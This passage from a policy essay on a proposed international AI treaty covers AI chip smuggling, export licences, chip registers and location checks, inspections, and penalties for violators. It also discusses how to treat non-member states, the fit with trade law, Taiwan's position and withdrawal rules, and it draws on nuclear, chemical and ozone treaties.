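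The second estimate was much higher. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist argued that smuggling had seriously weakened the American controls. They combined open-source evidence with a probabilistic model, which assigns a range to each uncertain quantity and calculates the spread of possible totals. According to CNAS's announcement of the paper, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They expected so much smuggling partly because American chips had better performance and software than those on legal sale in China, and because past smugglers had rarely been penalized.

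The upper end of the estimate is more than ten times the lower end, so it can't show whether smuggling rose or fell from one year to the next. The median, 140,000 H100s, is only about 1% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, too small a share to show up in sales figures. If those chips were all in one data centre, they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over a week. But smuggled chips go to many buyers, few of whom could attempt such a run.

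Later reporting supports a large figure. Epoch AI finds that press investigations in 2024 confirmed the think tank's earlier expectation of larger smuggling operations, and that the American restriction on Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 gave buyers another reason to smuggle. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China over the next three months. At the H100 price given by Scher and colleagues, that would buy about 32,000 chips, or 128,000 a year at that rate. This is close to the think tank's median, but partly by luck, because many of the chips were newer, more expensive models.

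Criminal cases show only the minimum extent of smuggling. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. In one case, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In another, prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that people connected with the server maker Super Micro had set out dummy servers to deceive auditors while the real ones went to China. The IAEA's guide to concealment methods describes the same trick using dummy fuel assemblies.

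In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over the smuggling of 74 servers worth nearly $40 million. One defendant had written, "Please ask the driver to prepare a forklift," according to a New York Times investigation carried in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion and that the newest systems, at nearly two tonnes, were too big to smuggle.

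### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how slowly an investigation can move even when officials suspect the right buyer early. American investigators began looking into it in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list of companies not to sell to. That month, a US Commerce Department official and Singaporean police questioned Megaspeed's chair, Alice Huang, and the police took her passport.

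*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off. The New York Times found shipping records for more than $800 million worth of equipment containing Nvidia chips over eight months. A seller's block list can miss sales by intermediaries, such as the server makers through which Nvidia sells many of its chips. According to the Times, only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on complying with export laws.

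In late October 2026 the Times reported that Jensen Huang had a connection to Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and that American officials had concluded she was passing information to Beijing. China denies this. He admitted an affair and resigned on 12 November. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) noted that nobody had accused him or Nvidia of smuggling. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*), and Nvidia confirmed his return. The board also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls. Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reports that an independent investigation into whether foreign intelligence had targeted him continues.

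The US government put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List the same week. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with goods covered by American export rules, and officials will refuse it by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The government cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys American export law. Alibaba, whose Singaporean subsidiary is also on the list, calls that listing a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

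The listing came seventeen months after the questioning in Singapore. A low standard of proof lets officials act on suspicion, but in this case they acted long after most of the equipment had been delivered. If inspectors under the draft treaty took that long to respond, the owner of 1,000 hidden H100s could complete more than forty forbidden training runs in the meantime.

### Licences for five countries

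The export rule of November 2026 also tries to prevent diversion by requiring exporters to get a licence before they send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees an unacceptable risk that the chips will be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials, according to A&O Shearman.

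Officials decide applications case by case. They consider American security, how well the country's own export controls work and how closely it cooperates with the bureau on enforcement. A government can therefore improve its companies' chances by investigating smugglers itself. But cooperation may not always be enough. Singapore's police helped to question Megaspeed's chair and arrested Aperia's chief executive, yet Singapore is still on the list.

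Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore stock a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. According to the National Law Review, each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its processing performance and the quantity. This gives the government part of a chip register for these countries, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check later that the chips are still where the exporter reported sending them.

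Smugglers can respond by moving to a sixth country, and the bureau may not notice until that country's imports have jumped. The rule has also caused diplomatic friction. Moroses (2026) reported that China said the rule went against a consensus between the two countries' leaders.

### Applied Materials and the price of a breach

Chipmaking machines are bigger than servers and have fewer makers, but the largest recent case still took years to settle. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, agreed to pay $252.5 million over machines for SMIC, which the United States had put on the Entity List in December 2020. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) describes allegations that, between November 2020 and July 2022, the company and its Korean subsidiary made or attempted 56 shipments of ion implanters, which fire charged atoms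 into silicon to change its electrical properties.

Applied Materials partly built the machines in the United States and sent them to South Korea with the remaining components. Its subsidiary assembled and tested them there, then shipped them to China. The company believed the work in Korea made the machines foreign products, exempt from the American licence requirement. The bureau disagreed because production had begun in the United States and the work abroad involved few or no foreign parts shipped from elsewhere.

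The shipments were worth about $126 million, and the fine was twice that, the legal maximum. It was the bureau's second-largest ever, yet less than 1% of Applied Materials' annual revenue. The company must carry out two internal audits. For three years, the government can activate a suspended ban on the company's exports if the company breaks the terms. The Justice Department and the financial regulator closed their investigations without action.

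Whether such a fine deters depends on the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a company makes a profit of 40 cents on each dollar of illegal sales and faces a fine of two dollars. On average, the fine exceeds the profit only if

chance of paying the fine > 0.40 ÷ 2 = 20%

This leaves out prison, lost export rights and damage to the company's reputation, which can matter more than the fine. In 1987, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned within hours of a US Senate vote to shut the company out of the American market over a subsidiary's sales to the Soviet Union. But a small trading company set up to move one shipment has no reputation to lose and can close before investigators arrive, and fining a company of any size does not recover the machines.

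### Registers, location checks and inspections

A chip register would record each processor's serial number and owner from the factory onwards, with every resale. Inspectors could then check a large data centre by examining a small random sample. If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one gap is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

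If 1% of a site's chips are missing, inspecting a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of detecting the loss, whether the site should contain 10,000 chips or 100,000. The method fails if the owner can substitute dummies or borrow chips from another site during the inspection. Inspectors would therefore need to verify each sampled chip's identity electronically and sometimes visit several sites at once.

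Location checks could reduce the need for visits. A trusted computer sends a chip a request and times the reply, which only that chip can produce because it requires a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go there and back, so a chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

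CNAS (2024) proposed hardware mechanisms because shell companies make the existing controls easy to evade. A front company can lie about who owns a server, but it can't make a signal travel faster to fake a chip's location. Still, a late response may be due to a congested network, and an owner can disconnect a chip for legitimate reasons, so the rule has to specify how long a chip may go without responding. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can also use another device to respond in its place. Even a chip in its permitted location may be used remotely by a customer in a forbidden country.

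The Chip Security Act would require such checks on controlled American chips within six months of becoming law, and make exporters report suspected diversion. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and in 2026 its supporters were still urging Congress to pass it. Without waiting for the bill to pass, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would begin requiring buyers outside the United States to use software that identifies where their AI servers are. The requirement would cover only Nvidia's products, and a government would have to verify the results itself before relying on them.

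Registers and location checks miss chips that never entered the system, so a treaty would also need inspections of undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections", in which a member names a suspect site and inspectors can set out within 12 hours. The accused state may not refuse, although three quarters of the executive council can stop the inspection. No member has requested one, partly because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. Drafters could reduce this political risk by letting the inspectorate choose some sites itself.

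### Informants and investigators

Insiders have revealed secret programmes that inspections had not uncovered. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991 in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, as Wasil and colleagues recount, but it came to light only after one senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and another to the United States in 1992.

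Engineers who install servers or service machines could report forbidden AI transfers. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give informants between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. For the Applied Materials fine, the reward would have been between $25 million and $76 million. Rewards of that size would attract false reports, and few employees in China could safely collect a reward. A treaty would have to offer informants protection, and perhaps asylum, as well as money.

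Somebody must then follow up the reports. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. More officers could visit more buyers if host governments consented, but in the Megaspeed case investigators had already identified the company and questioned its chair. They lacked a quick way to stop deliveries while they investigated. The parties to a treaty could let a treaty body suspend deliveries to a buyer for, say, sixty days on reasonable suspicion, with compensation if the buyer turned out to be innocent.

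### When a state breaks the treaty

Fines and prison sentences apply to companies and people under national law. When a company smuggles chips, its government has broken a treaty only if it took part or neglected a duty to prevent the sale. The UN Security Council imposed such a duty for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to have and enforce export controls. An AI treaty would need to list what a government must do after a suspected breach, such as open an investigation within a set time and share the shipping records. Otherwise a government could protect smugglers and deny knowing about them.

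If a state itself is responsible, an inspectorate can do little on its own. The IAEA's board reports breaches to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorize force. It reported Iran, and years of sanctions helped bring about the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits and intensive inspections in exchange for relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept to the limits at first but reduced its compliance as the sanctions tightened. A state has less reason to comply again if it expects the penalties to continue.

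The Security Council can't act against a state that one of its permanent members protects. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russian vetoes blocked stronger measures. The obstacle is greater for Article I of the NPT, because the five states it binds all have a veto and could use it to block their own punishment.

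The American and Chinese vetoes in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues create the same weakness. If either country broke the agreement, the other could respond only with its own measures. For example, under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Washington responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could any longer check whether the other did, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

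Smaller parties are easier to penalize because they depend on others for chips. Under the agreement, a party that refuses an inspection could automatically lose new deliveries and machine servicing until it lets inspectors in. The penalty would start without a vote, so no ally could veto it. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, which has let Russia block updates to the arrangement's control lists since invading Ukraine, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it.

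Military strikes can destroy equipment, but they can also end inspections. In June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. The agency could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for roughly ten significant quantities. Inspectors would have an even harder task after an attack on a data centre, because the owner might have copied the model's weights to another country beforehand.

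## How should a treaty treat states that stay outside it?

A state that never joined an AI treaty can't break it, so the treaty's inspections and automatic penalties don't apply to that state. Members can still decide what to sell it, what to buy from it and on what terms to let it join.

Article I of the NPT gives little guidance on this because it treats members and outsiders alike. It forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to give a bomb to either Germany, which is a member, or Pakistan, which never signed. Article III(2) is more relevant, but it makes nuclear supply conditional on safeguards rather than membership. The treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer are better models for drafters who want to deny outsiders something that members may have.

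### Trade rules for poisons and CFCs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their civilian uses. Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, only to other members, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 includes weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into both mustard gas and ink. Since April 2000, members may not sell these chemicals to outsiders or buy them from outsiders. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, including phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. A member may sell these to an outsider if the buyer's government certifies that they are for permitted uses and won't go to anyone else.

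The prospect of lost trade influenced even the United States. In 1997 the American chemical industry's trade association warned that companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate approved the convention five days before it came into force. But Egypt, Israel and North Korea still haven't joined despite the trade rules, probably because their reasons for staying out are military.

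An AI treaty could grade its trade rules in the same way. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires authorization to sell even ordinary phone and computer chips to a non-party. Requiring only a certificate for these chips, like the one for Schedule 3 chemicals, would let most of that trade continue, while AI chips and the machines that make them would stay under a stricter rule.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has broader trade rules. Under the original wording in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, each party had a year after the protocol entered into force to ban imports from non-parties of the controlled chemicals, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties either, and amendments extended the export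 ban to every party. Parties now need export and import licences even to trade the chemicals with each other, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*.

Manufactured goods were harder to cover. The parties could list products that contained CFCs, such as air conditioners, and refuse them from non-parties. The protocol also required them to consider banning goods that were made with controlled chemicals but no longer contained them. In 1993 they decided that such a ban wasn't feasible for CFCs, since nobody can tell from a finished circuit board which solvent cleaned it. The proposed coalition of middle powers, which would restrict imports of AI services from outsiders, would have the same problem, because officials can block a foreign chatbot but can't tell whether a foreign company used one to write the software it sells.

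The protocol restricts know-how less strictly. In UNEP's text, each party undertakes "to the fullest practicable extent to discourage" exports of the relevant technology to non-parties, and agrees not to subsidize or insure them. That is much weaker than limb (c) of the illustrative clause, which forbids assistance outright. But the rule on subsidies would be easy to copy, and a government can refuse to finance a foreign chip factory even if it can't stop its engineers from advising the factory.

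The protocol's most useful provision for AI is an exception that lets parties trade with a non-party that complies with its limits. The original text, as printed in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette, allowed imports from a non-party if the parties' joint meeting found that it fully complied and had submitted data to show it. A later amendment extended the exception to exports. Parties have also used it for each other. UNEP lists decisions applying it to Belgium, Poland and Portugal, and later to Kenya, Bolivia and others, in connection with the Beijing Amendment. Without such a rule, a government that is slow to ratify an amendment could be cut off from trade as if it had never joined.

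| | Sales to non-parties | Purchases from non-parties | How a non-party can regain trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, Schedules 1 and 2 | Banned | Banned | Join |
| Chemical weapons, Schedule 3 | Allowed with a government certificate | Allowed | Provide the certificate |
| Montreal Protocol | Banned | Banned, including some products | Join, or comply and submit data |
| Scher and colleagues' draft, AI chips and machines | Normally refused | No specific rule | Join |

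Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, but the trade bans were only part of the reason. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could delay their cuts by up to ten years. China and India still stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to help pay for substitutes, after which China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, whereas a country that gave up AI chips would have no comparable substitute to buy.

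### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Israel obtained its reactor at Dimona from France in the late 1950s, before the NPT existed. It has never signed the treaty or acknowledged having nuclear weapons, and since 1969 the United States has mostly not pressed it to do either. Israel has no nuclear power stations, so it lost little when suppliers made safeguards a condition of sale. A supply ban puts pressure only on states that want the goods, and less on those with a powerful ally.

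Pakistan faced heavier penalties for its weapons, but not consistently. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, restored aid when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, cut it off again in 1990 and restored it after the attacks of September 2001. China supplied Pakistan with power reactors and continued after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, arguing that the later reactors came under an older agreement. Pakistan could therefore expect each American penalty to end when the United States needed its help, and could turn to another supplier in the meantime.

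Denying India nuclear trade limited its reactors' output but did not stop its weapons programme. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation, and the United States later stopped supplying fuel. India built its own reactors and tested more weapons in 1998. But it has little good uranium ore, and by 2008 its reactors were running at roughly half capacity for lack of fuel. In September of that year the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection, keep its moratorium on testing and tighten its export controls.

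The exemption gave India access to much the same trade as Brazil, Japan and other members, although they had accepted inspection of everything and India kept eight reactors outside. Supporters could say that it brought more reactors under inspection and rewarded a country that, unlike Pakistan, had not let its weapons technology spread. Pakistan asked for the same terms and didn't get them. A government deciding whether to join an AI treaty could reasonably conclude that a large market and good relations with Washington are worth more than membership. The Montreal Protocol's exception avoids this by requiring full compliance and a decision by all the parties.

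North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, largely because the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. North Korea didn't accept comprehensive inspections until 1992, and inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it gave the three months' notice of withdrawal that Article X requires, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, claiming that only one day of the notice period remained, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea's claim to have left the treaty didn't stop the Security Council from imposing sanctions under Resolution 1718, but the Council did so only after the test.

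Other holdouts did join. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and entered the treaty in 1991, as apartheid was ending and Soviet and Cuban forces were leaving the region. Its government no longer thought it needed the bomb, and trade pressure alone might not have persuaded it of that.

### What would an AI agreement offer its members?

Even outsiders that build nothing dangerous cause problems for members. MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, points out that members would have to pay to monitor these states, that companies could move forbidden research to them, and that a few emigrating researchers could greatly strengthen a small programme. Foreign companies free of the treaty's costs could also undercut companies that comply, and the ones being undercut would then lobby their own governments not to join.

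The NPT deals with reluctant states partly through an exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article IV gave them a right to peaceful nuclear technology, with "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world" (UNODA text). Under Article VI, all parties promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for results. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so non-nuclear states could no longer make renewal depend on progress on these promises. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

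MIRI would offer members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs, and the founders would do much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive. Under the draft agreement, the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, also pay the regular budget. Belfield's proposed agency would both share the benefits of AI and check safeguards, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.

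The draft agreement is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the United States and China would accept the same ban on superintelligence as everyone else from the first day, instead of promising to negotiate about it later. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, including runs by American and Chinese companies. But a Brazilian hospital group that wanted to train a medium-sized model would also need both approvals, while no Brazilian official would have a say in what an American company trains.

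The draft also has something like the NPT's cut-off date of 1967. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets owners keep and use models they trained with more compute before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. Companies that already had them could keep selling access, while a newcomer in Nigeria or Indonesia could never legally train an equivalent. Under Article XIII, parties won't gain access to models they didn't train unless the owner allows it.

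Article V of the NPT required the charge for peaceful nuclear explosions to exclude the cost of research and development. An AI treaty could borrow this rule and require owners of older models to sell access to members on the same basis. Most of a model's cost lies in research and training, so the price would fall to roughly the cost of running it. Companies would resist, and their governments might have to compensate them.

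Excluded countries also have reason to doubt that access would last. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Countries that buy nuclear fuel had a similar worry, and the IAEA now keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose supply fails for political reasons. An AI agency could hold computing capacity and copies of approved models in several countries for the same purpose, if their owners agreed and the sites were secure.

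Control over future rules may matter even more. An amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member of the IAEA's board, and then binds only states that ratify it. Under the draft AI agreement, amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees. Other parties may send recommendations, which the council can ignore. A country could join on one set of terms, find that the United States and China had changed them, and have no remedy except withdrawal. Belfield expects a similar complaint that his chip agreement divides the world unfairly, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might object. Giving elected members seats on the council and letting a large majority of parties reject an amendment would address much of the objection, but would slow decisions.

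### A fifth of the world

The proposed middle-power coalition would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada have close to 30% of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its people, so they would need roughly 900 million more people. Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Bangladesh together would add about that many, and India alone would add far more. The population test therefore gives poorer countries influence over the terms, and gives India, which did well by staying out of the NPT, another chance to bargain.

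Neither test measures control over AI. India, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Spain, Canada and Brazil could satisfy both, yet none of them makes leading-edge chips, high-bandwidth memory or EUV machines, although Germany supplies mirrors and lasers for ASML. The Montreal Protocol used a more relevant measure. It needed ratification by eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. The NPT needed ratification by its three depositary governments (Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States) and forty other states. But an AI treaty that required its members to hold two thirds of the world's AI computing power couldn't start without the United States. The coalition's designers chose GDP and population to avoid that dependence. They could add a third condition, such as requiring at least two members that each dominate a stage of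 chipmaking.

Once the agreement was in force, members would respond to dangerous AI research outside its verification system with penalties fixed in advance. They would first tighten export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation as the research became more dangerous. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that the research amounts to an imminent armed attack. Acting together would spread any retaliation across the members, and outsiders would know what to expect because the triggers would be fixed.

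These penalties are credible against a small country but probably not against the United States. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its goods instead of retaliating, and an embargo would cost it much more. An attack on a superpower's data centres would risk a nuclear war. The proposal's designers argue that superpowers would join to gain an advantage over each other, because if either China or the United States joined, the other would face isolation. But the one that joined would have to stop its most advanced work while its rival might finish its own. The designers accept that a superpower may tolerate even complete isolation once it thinks superintelligence is near, so the coalition would have to grow before then.

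### If China or the United States stays out

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years. On these estimates, the parties to a treaty would have time to act if only smaller states stayed outside it, but very little if the United States or China did.

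China has repeatedly called US chip controls an abuse of export controls that stretches national security to preserve US technological dominance, and says they disrupt global supply chains. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold back other countries' AI. In 2021 it sponsored a UN resolution on the principle that non-proliferation controls should not obstruct developing countries' peaceful use of technology. Non-nuclear states make much the same argument from Article IV of the NPT. China also licenses its own strategic exports, so it mainly objects to controls aimed at it and to rules that others wrote without it.

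China can also retaliate. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all its gallium, a metal used in some chips. In December 2024 it banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States, one day after Washington tightened its controls on memory and chipmaking tools. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks some car factories stopped because they lacked magnets. That October it announced rules covering foreign-made goods that contained as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, and said it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. It suspended those rules the next month under a truce with Washington. Such pressure had already helped persuade Washington to drop its order on chip design software.

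A middle power is more exposed to retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its products, and carmakers on several continents cut production or warned that they would have to. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. If a treaty requires the Netherlands to keep ASML's chipmaking machines from China for decades, other members will need to share its losses.

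Retaliation loses force over time because buyers find other sources. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian mine and reduced its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60%. Members of a supply agreement could prepare by building shared stocks of magnets and metals before they announce any new control. These stocks would help with a shortage of a year or two, but replacing China's refineries would take much longer.

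If the United States stayed outside the treaty, it would be even harder to pressure, although nearly all its best AI chips are made in Taiwan. The United States designs those chips, owns the largest data centres and defends several of the coalition's likely members. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI models for robots, plans to run on about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. According to Brookings, Washington could respond to an independent middle-power bloc by adding conditions to chip licences and cloud contracts or by using its security relationships as leverage.

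The United States may already object to such blocs. It leads Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The State Department drafted a letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, telling governments that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was apparently the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members, though the draft didn't name China. Kazakhstan had joined both groups. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

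Brookings advises middle powers to pool resources and keep alternatives open, and warns that using their lithography machines and memory chips to pressure others would invite confrontation. Forethought, which considers it unclear which country will build superintelligence first, advises them to take advantage of the United States' need for their help against China. Neither approach would make a superpower stop developing AI. A halt like the one Scher and colleagues want therefore could not work with one superpower outside the treaty, but a non-transfer rule still could if its purpose were to keep AI from smaller states and armed groups.

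### Would trade law allow it?

A ban on selling chips to outsiders conflicts with two basic rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. Members must generally treat each other's trade equally, and may not ban exports. In December 2022, China cited these rules in a WTO complaint about the American chip controls. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO. The two governments held consultations, but by 2025 the case had gone no further.

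The security exception in GATT Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. One of these specifically covers fissionable materials such as uranium. Suppliers of AI chips would instead have to argue that they were restricting goods bound, directly or indirectly, for a military establishment, or acting during a war or "other emergency in international relations". Restricting chips sold to a Brazilian bank, for example, would be hard to justify on either ground.

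In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that judges can check whether such an emergency exists. It accepted Russia's defence because relations between the two countries had broken down. In 2022 another panel rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding no emergency of the required gravity. Washington appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no judges since 2020, so the ruling has no legal force. But China could obtain an enforceable ruling against the European Union, Japan, Britain or Canada, because these middle powers have joined it in an arrangement that replaces those appeals with binding arbitration.

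Drafters have two safer options. Article XXI also protects action under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so a Security Council resolution could authorize the ban if none of the five permanent members vetoed it. The WTO could instead grant a waiver, as it did in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants trade rough diamonds only with each other to keep rebel groups from selling them. A waiver formally needs the support of three quarters of the members, but the WTO normally decides by consensus, and a large country facing exclusion from the chip trade would probably object.

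### Taiwan

Taiwan is a member of the WTO as a "separate customs territory", so it could bring such a complaint itself. It can't join treaties open only to states, so the ban on Schedule 2 chemicals appears to apply to it, although it has offered to follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. Taiwan cut its use of ozone-damaging chemicals on roughly the industrialized countries' timetable, partly to avoid trade restrictions.

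Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan accept routine and challenge inspections, modelled on its nuclear arrangement. The government in Taipei ratified the NPT in 1970 as the Republic of China and lost its UN seat to Beijing the next year, but IAEA inspectors continued to visit. The United States supplied Taiwan's reactor fuel and much of its defence, and used the influence this gave it in the 1970s and again in 1988 to end work that could have led to a bomb.

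Chip inspections would be more delicate because China would help to run them. If the agreement treated Taiwan like a party, every new machine for TSMC's AI chip factories would need the Executive Council's consensus, which would give Beijing a veto over the island's most important industry. If it treated Taiwan as an outsider, officials would normally refuse the machines. A special arrangement could avoid both results. It would authorize in advance the equipment TSMC needs to replace worn machines and maintain an agreed output, and its inspectors would come from neither China nor the United States. Fisheries treaties already admit Taiwan as a "fishing entity" alongside China. But Beijing would have more to gain from this agreement than from any fisheries treaty, so it might insist on the veto.

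### Leaving with the factories

A country could also join, buy chips and machines as a member, and then leave. The draft agreement requires twelve months' notice, compared with three months in the NPT. During that year the departing state must move its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines abroad to a place the council approves, or permanently disable them. After leaving, it can still face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack if it works towards superintelligence.

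A government that wants to keep its chips has little reason to cooperate once it has given notice of withdrawal. If it expelled inspectors on the first day, it could use 10,000 H100s to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, well before the notice expired. The rule also makes joining riskier, since a country that builds an industry under the agreement must destroy or surrender it if it later withdraws because it finds the council's decisions intolerable.

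Nuclear suppliers have tried to solve this through sales contracts. American nuclear cooperation agreements generally give the United States the right to demand the return of nuclear material and equipment if the buyer tests a bomb or ends its safeguards. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged all suppliers to ask for similar rights when a state leaves the NPT. But recovering a reactor from an unwilling owner is difficult, and Canada never got back the one that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

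With chips, suppliers could act without entering the country. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Both depend on hardware that isn't ready. Members could begin with simpler measures, such as leasing chips instead of selling them and placing some shared data centres in third countries. They could also supply spare parts for chipmaking machines in small batches, so that a state planning to leave couldn't stockpile them.

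## Have supply controls slowed the states they were aimed at?

Supply controls such as leases, embargoes and rationed spare parts are worthwhile only if they delay a country in getting what it can't buy. Governments used them to try to slow the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and have used them against nuclear programmes since the 1960s and Chinese AI since October 2022. Nobody can observe how these countries would have done without the controls, so researchers have to estimate the effect from indirect evidence.

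### Nine nuclear-armed states

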